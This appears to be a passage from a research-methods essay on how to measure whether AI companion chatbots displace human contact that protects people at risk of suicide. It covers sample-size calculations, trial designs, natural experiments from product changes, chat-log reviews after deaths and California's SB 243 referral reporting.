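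This also accounts for people who never tell anyone. If 40 of 100 people tell someone after 10 days on average and the other 60 stay silent, an average based on the 40 would suggest that others find out quickly. The time between a person's disclosure to a chatbot and another person learning of it is still worth recording for a company's own alerts, provided that the clock stops only when someone has read the message. Alerts can fail before then. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report that found such failures.

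### Why deaths alone cannot settle it

Deaths are what everyone wants to prevent, so they seem the obvious thing to count. But there are too few of them, statistically speaking, for a study to detect a plausible effect. The World Health Organization put the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Suppose that AI companions raised that rate by 25%. The number of deaths a trial would need comes from Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* sets out:

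*D* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / [(ln HR)² × *p*(1 − *p*)].

Here HR is the hazard ratio and *p* is the share of people in one of the groups. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With two equal groups and a hazard ratio of 1.25,

*D* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.223² × 0.25) ≈ 630 deaths.

One group would have 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people a year and the other about 11.1, an average of 10.0. A study would need about 6.3 million person-years to observe 630 deaths, for example by following 3.15 million people in each group for a year.

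A 25% average rise is also a generous assumption. If only one user in five lost contact, and only their risk rose by 25%, the average rise would be 5%. Detecting that would take about 13,200 deaths and 145 million person-years.

Counting human contacts is far easier. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two group averages, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*².

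The deactivation experiment's effect on in-person interactions was 0.183 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that large would take about 470 people per group, and a two-week trial with that many people would cover 36 person-years. The total of 970 people given earlier was based on the rounded effect, 0.18.

The table compares these with two real trial plans for preventing suicidal behaviour. *The PRINTEMPS study* tested promoting a French suicide prevention app, and its planners calculated how many people they would have needed if they had randomised individuals instead of localities. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* planned to offer two programmes to patients at raised risk.

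| Outcome | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 25% rise from 8.9 per 100,000 a year | 6.3 million for a year |
| Suicide, group with a rate of 500 per 100,000 | 25% rise | 112,000 for a year |
| Suicides and attempts, French population | Fall from 0.215% to 0.190% a year | 1.23 million for a year |
| Attempts, American patients at raised risk | 25% fall from 3.8% in 18 months | 19,500 in three groups |
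| In-person interactions | 0.183 standard deviations | 940 for two weeks |

The two plans used a stricter significance threshold than the other rows, and the American one was designed for 90% power. Even so, suicide attempts among people at risk are a workable middle ground to measure. A large health system could run a trial with 19,500 patients, though it would be expensive.

Suicide deaths would be hard to interpret even in a large enough sample. A company with hundreds of millions of users could get enough person-years by matching its records to death registers, but people choose whether to use a chatbot, so users and non-users would differ from the start. A difference in death rates also wouldn't show whether lost contact or bad replies had caused it. If a chatbot calmed some users and isolated others, the rate might not change at all.

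A trial that counts people's contacts with others could show conclusively that chatbots reduce them without showing whether anyone's risk of suicide had changed. To estimate that change, researchers would have to rely on the evidence that contact protects people, which is mostly observational and doesn't show how many deaths a weekly phone call prevents.

### Taking AI away from people at risk

A deactivation experiment with people at risk would most directly estimate the loss of incidental protection. Recruiting them from the general public would be slow. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants. At that rate, with one participant in twenty at risk, finding 940 at-risk participants would mean screening nearly 240,000 people. Recruiting through clinics, as the Spanish researchers did, would be much quicker, but it would leave out people who have not told a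 professional about their risk.

The larger obstacle is keeping participants safe. A deactivation trial could borrow safeguards from researchers who study suicidal thoughts by phone. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, the researchers wrote a safety plan with each participant and reviewed answers about suicide three times a day. If someone reported self-harm or scored above 4 out of 6 for suicidal thoughts, an investigator contacted them within 15 minutes of the warning and called their parents if they didn't respond within another 15 minutes.

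Researchers disagree about whether these studies should respond to risk in real time. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) includes real-time responses in its guidance. *SIMON*, a four-week phone study, followed most of that guidance and admitted people at high risk, but gave participants helpline details instead of responding in real time. It argues that experts don't agree on how to judge someone's current risk, and that answers reach the researchers only when a phone is on Wi-Fi. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* adds that intervening every time can defeat a study's purpose and discourage honest answers, although taking part in such studies is unlikely to make anyone more suicidal.

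SIMON's choice is defensible for a study that only observes, but it would be much harder to defend in a deactivation trial, where the researchers have taken something away and are responsible for what follows. They would have to respond quickly, and their calls would also be human contact. Giving both groups the same safeguards and not counting the calls would keep the comparison fair. The result would still describe people who have a research team looking out for them, and losses outside a trial could do more harm.

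In the original experiment, participants lost an $80 bonus if they went back to AI. Someone in a crisis should be able to turn the chatbot back on at once and still get paid. More people will then resume using it, but the safeguard justifies the larger sample this requires. If stopping completely raises contacts by 0.183 standard deviations but three in ten people resume, the average difference falls to about 0.13, and each group needs about 960 people instead of 470.

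A gentler version would recruit people who already want to use their chatbot less, so nobody would give up one they wanted to keep. Researchers could help half of them cut down now and the other half a month later, then compare the two groups' contact with other people during the month in between. The results might not apply to people who are content with their chatbot, some of whom may have lost the most contact.

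### Chatbots that do or don't steer users towards people

Researchers could also let everyone keep a chatbot and vary how it behaves. One version could act as a bridge between distressed users and other people, as Ajmani and colleagues recommend, for example by helping users write a message to a friend. The other would run on the same model without this feature. Researchers would then compare how many people in each group told someone about their suicidal thoughts, and how many people each participant saw.

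Such a trial tests whether a change in chatbot design can restore human contact. It doesn't estimate how much contact chatbots have displaced, since both groups have a chatbot, but its result is more useful to a company deciding what to build. There is probably room for improvement, as *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often failing to refer users to help.

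Ethics limit how much the two versions of the AI companion can differ. Both would have to give crisis information, and neither could be designed to keep people from their friends, although that would test the harm most directly. The version that steers users toward other people also carries risks, because the nearest person may have caused the crisis. It should ask whether the user feels safe talking to someone before suggesting that person.

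Companies are best placed to run these trials, and some already experiment on companion users. Chai, a companion app, tried hiding all but the last 14 days of users' chat history, and users objected because they went back to old conversations. People who agree to an app's terms of service have not agreed to a study of suicide risk, so a company would need to ask them separately. It would also need to publish the plan beforehand and let outsiders analyse the data.

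### Product changes as natural experiments

Companies also change their products suddenly, for reasons unrelated to any one user's life. These changes can serve as natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control divide people into something like treatment and control groups.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without notice after the Italian data protection authority intervened. Seven weeks later it restored the feature for existing users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts in Replika communities on Reddit before the change with 9,721 afterwards. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). De Freitas and colleagues say that this comparison can't establish causation. People posted far more after the change, presumably because upset users had more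 to say, so the mix of people posting probably changed.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied such events more systematically. They listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, model changes and new limits on use, and had enough data to analyse 19. They collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after, and software flagged signs of distress. Their model, an interrupted time series, has this form for each event:

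distress on day *t* = baseline + trend × *t* + jump at the change + change in trend afterwards.

The model also adjusts for changes over the same period in communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If a news event raised distress everywhere one week, the estimate of the chatbot's effect should not include that rise.

After an average disruption, the odds that a post showed signs of suicidal thoughts jumped by 11.5%, with an interval from about 1% lower to 25% higher. The jump was about 46% larger when the change took away something users relied on to keep the relationship going. Loneliness jumped more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. The researchers mostly chose events that had already drawn complaints, which would exaggerate the average, and they measured what communities posted, so they can't tell whether any one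 person got worse.

These results show that sudden removal can hurt people, so deactivation trials should give participants notice, keep their conversations, and set a date when the chatbot comes back. But they are weak evidence about displacement, because people would be upset to lose a companion whether or not it had replaced their friends. If it had, contact with friends should rise in the weeks after the change, and neither team measured that. Fourteen days may also be too short, since the gap in socialising was still widening when the deactivation experiment ended.

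Character.AI's limits on under-18s offer a better comparison because age decided who lost access. In late 2025, the company first limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then, from 25 November, stopped them from having these chats at all. Researchers could compare changes in human contact among users just under 18 and users just over 18 during the same months. Both groups live through the same holidays and exams, so the difference between their changes would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of losing access.

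Minors who gave false ages would weaken a study based on the company's age limits. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, the company enforced those limits poorly and young people reportedly still got in. Others could have moved to another chatbot. If four in ten minors kept chatting somewhere, the measured effect would be 60% of the true one, and the study would need nearly three times as many people to detect it.

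The main requirement is a count of contacts from before the change, and companies rarely give enough warning to collect one. Adam's Law does, because its default time limits on children's chatbot use mostly take effect on 1 July 2027. A team that started now would have almost seven months to record how often teenagers in California and elsewhere see people. The limits would affect only heavy users, so the team would have to seek them out. Companies might also apply the limits in every state, which would spoil the comparison.

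Researchers don't cause the distress in a natural experiment, so their ethical burden is lighter, but they still have one. Do and colleagues acknowledge that people who post in a crisis may not expect researchers to analyse their words. To protect these people, they reported only community-wide figures, which also meant they could not help anyone in danger. A team that surveyed teenagers directly could help, so it would need safeguards like those of a trial.

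### Reviewing deaths with the chat logs

In a psychological autopsy, researchers reconstruct the last months of someone who has died by suicide from records and interviews with relatives. Chat logs would add what the person told an AI and when, and the interviews would show what anyone else knew. Comparing the two could establish how often people who died had told only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts.

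How a review selects its cases matters more than how much detail it has on each one. Lawsuits and newspaper essays describe a few unusual cases in depth, but a review should start from every suicide in an area over a set period. Official records make this possible in some places. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial*, for a suicide prevention programme in New South Wales, uses Australia's national coronial database to count deaths and ambulance, emergency and hospital records to count attempts. If 200 people died in the area and 10% had confided in a chatbot, the review would have 20 people's chat logs. If half of those 20 had told no human, the 95% interval for the true share of chatbot users who told no human would run from about 27% to 73%. Several regions would have to pool their reviews to get a more precise estimate.

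A review should also include a comparison group of users who had suicidal thoughts of similar severity but lived. If half of those who died had told only a chatbot, but so had half of the comparison group, the figure would be no evidence that telling only a chatbot is dangerous. Reviewers should read both sets of logs without knowing who died, because that knowledge would lead them to see warnings in the logs. Even then, the comparison couldn't show whom users would have told without the chatbot.

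People who have died can't consent to researchers reading their chat logs, which may contain secrets about their health, their sexuality or other people. The relative who gives permission may be someone they complained about. A reasonable rule would be to have trained reviewers extract only a few facts, such as the date of the first disclosure and whether the chatbot suggested telling someone, and to let relatives choose not to hear them. Users could also decide in advance whether researchers may read their chats after their death, but companies would have to build a setting for this.

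### What California's reports will count

California's SB 243 will produce the first regular official figures on crisis referrals by companion chatbots. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports.

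A count of referrals is only an indirect measure of protective contact. It would rise if more users disclosed suicidal thoughts, if the app grew, or if the company made its detector more sensitive. It would not distinguish one person who got 50 referrals from 50 people who got one each. Because chatbots often fail to refer people, the count would also understate disclosures, and a company whose chatbot missed most of them would report a reassuringly low number.

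According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits and made operators count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The public could then have compared detections with referrals to calculate how often a company responded. The enacted law dropped those counts and the audits, and it limits the report to the items listed in the law. It also bars the report from including any information about individual users, which protects their privacy but prevents researchers from linking a referral to what happened to the user afterward.

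Three more numbers would make the reports useful: how many different users received a referral, how many users the app had, and how many referred users told the chatbot, when it asked a few days later, that they had talked to someone. Companies could publish each number without identifying anyone. The last would rely on self-reports and miss users who never came back, but no company now publishes a closer measure of whether referred users talk to someone.

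### Studies under way

In September 2026, OpenAI opened a $5 million call for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with awards of up to $1 million, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). Applications closed on 6 October, and OpenAI promised decisions by 13 November. It scores proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, even ones unfavourable to AI companies. That is a good criterion, but OpenAI also chooses which studies to fund, and it has the most to lose from a finding of displacement. Three weeks before the call opened, it had announced a restricted version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so the researchers it funds will have missed the chance to measure teenagers' human contact before that change.

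*A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the AI Psychological Research Coalition, a group of independent researchers, held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and put its members into working groups. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped to convene it, has surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state. Roughly two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. This preference doesn't show that they have lost friends, but they would be an obvious group to follow. A school could record whom they eat lunch with now and check whether they still do in a year.
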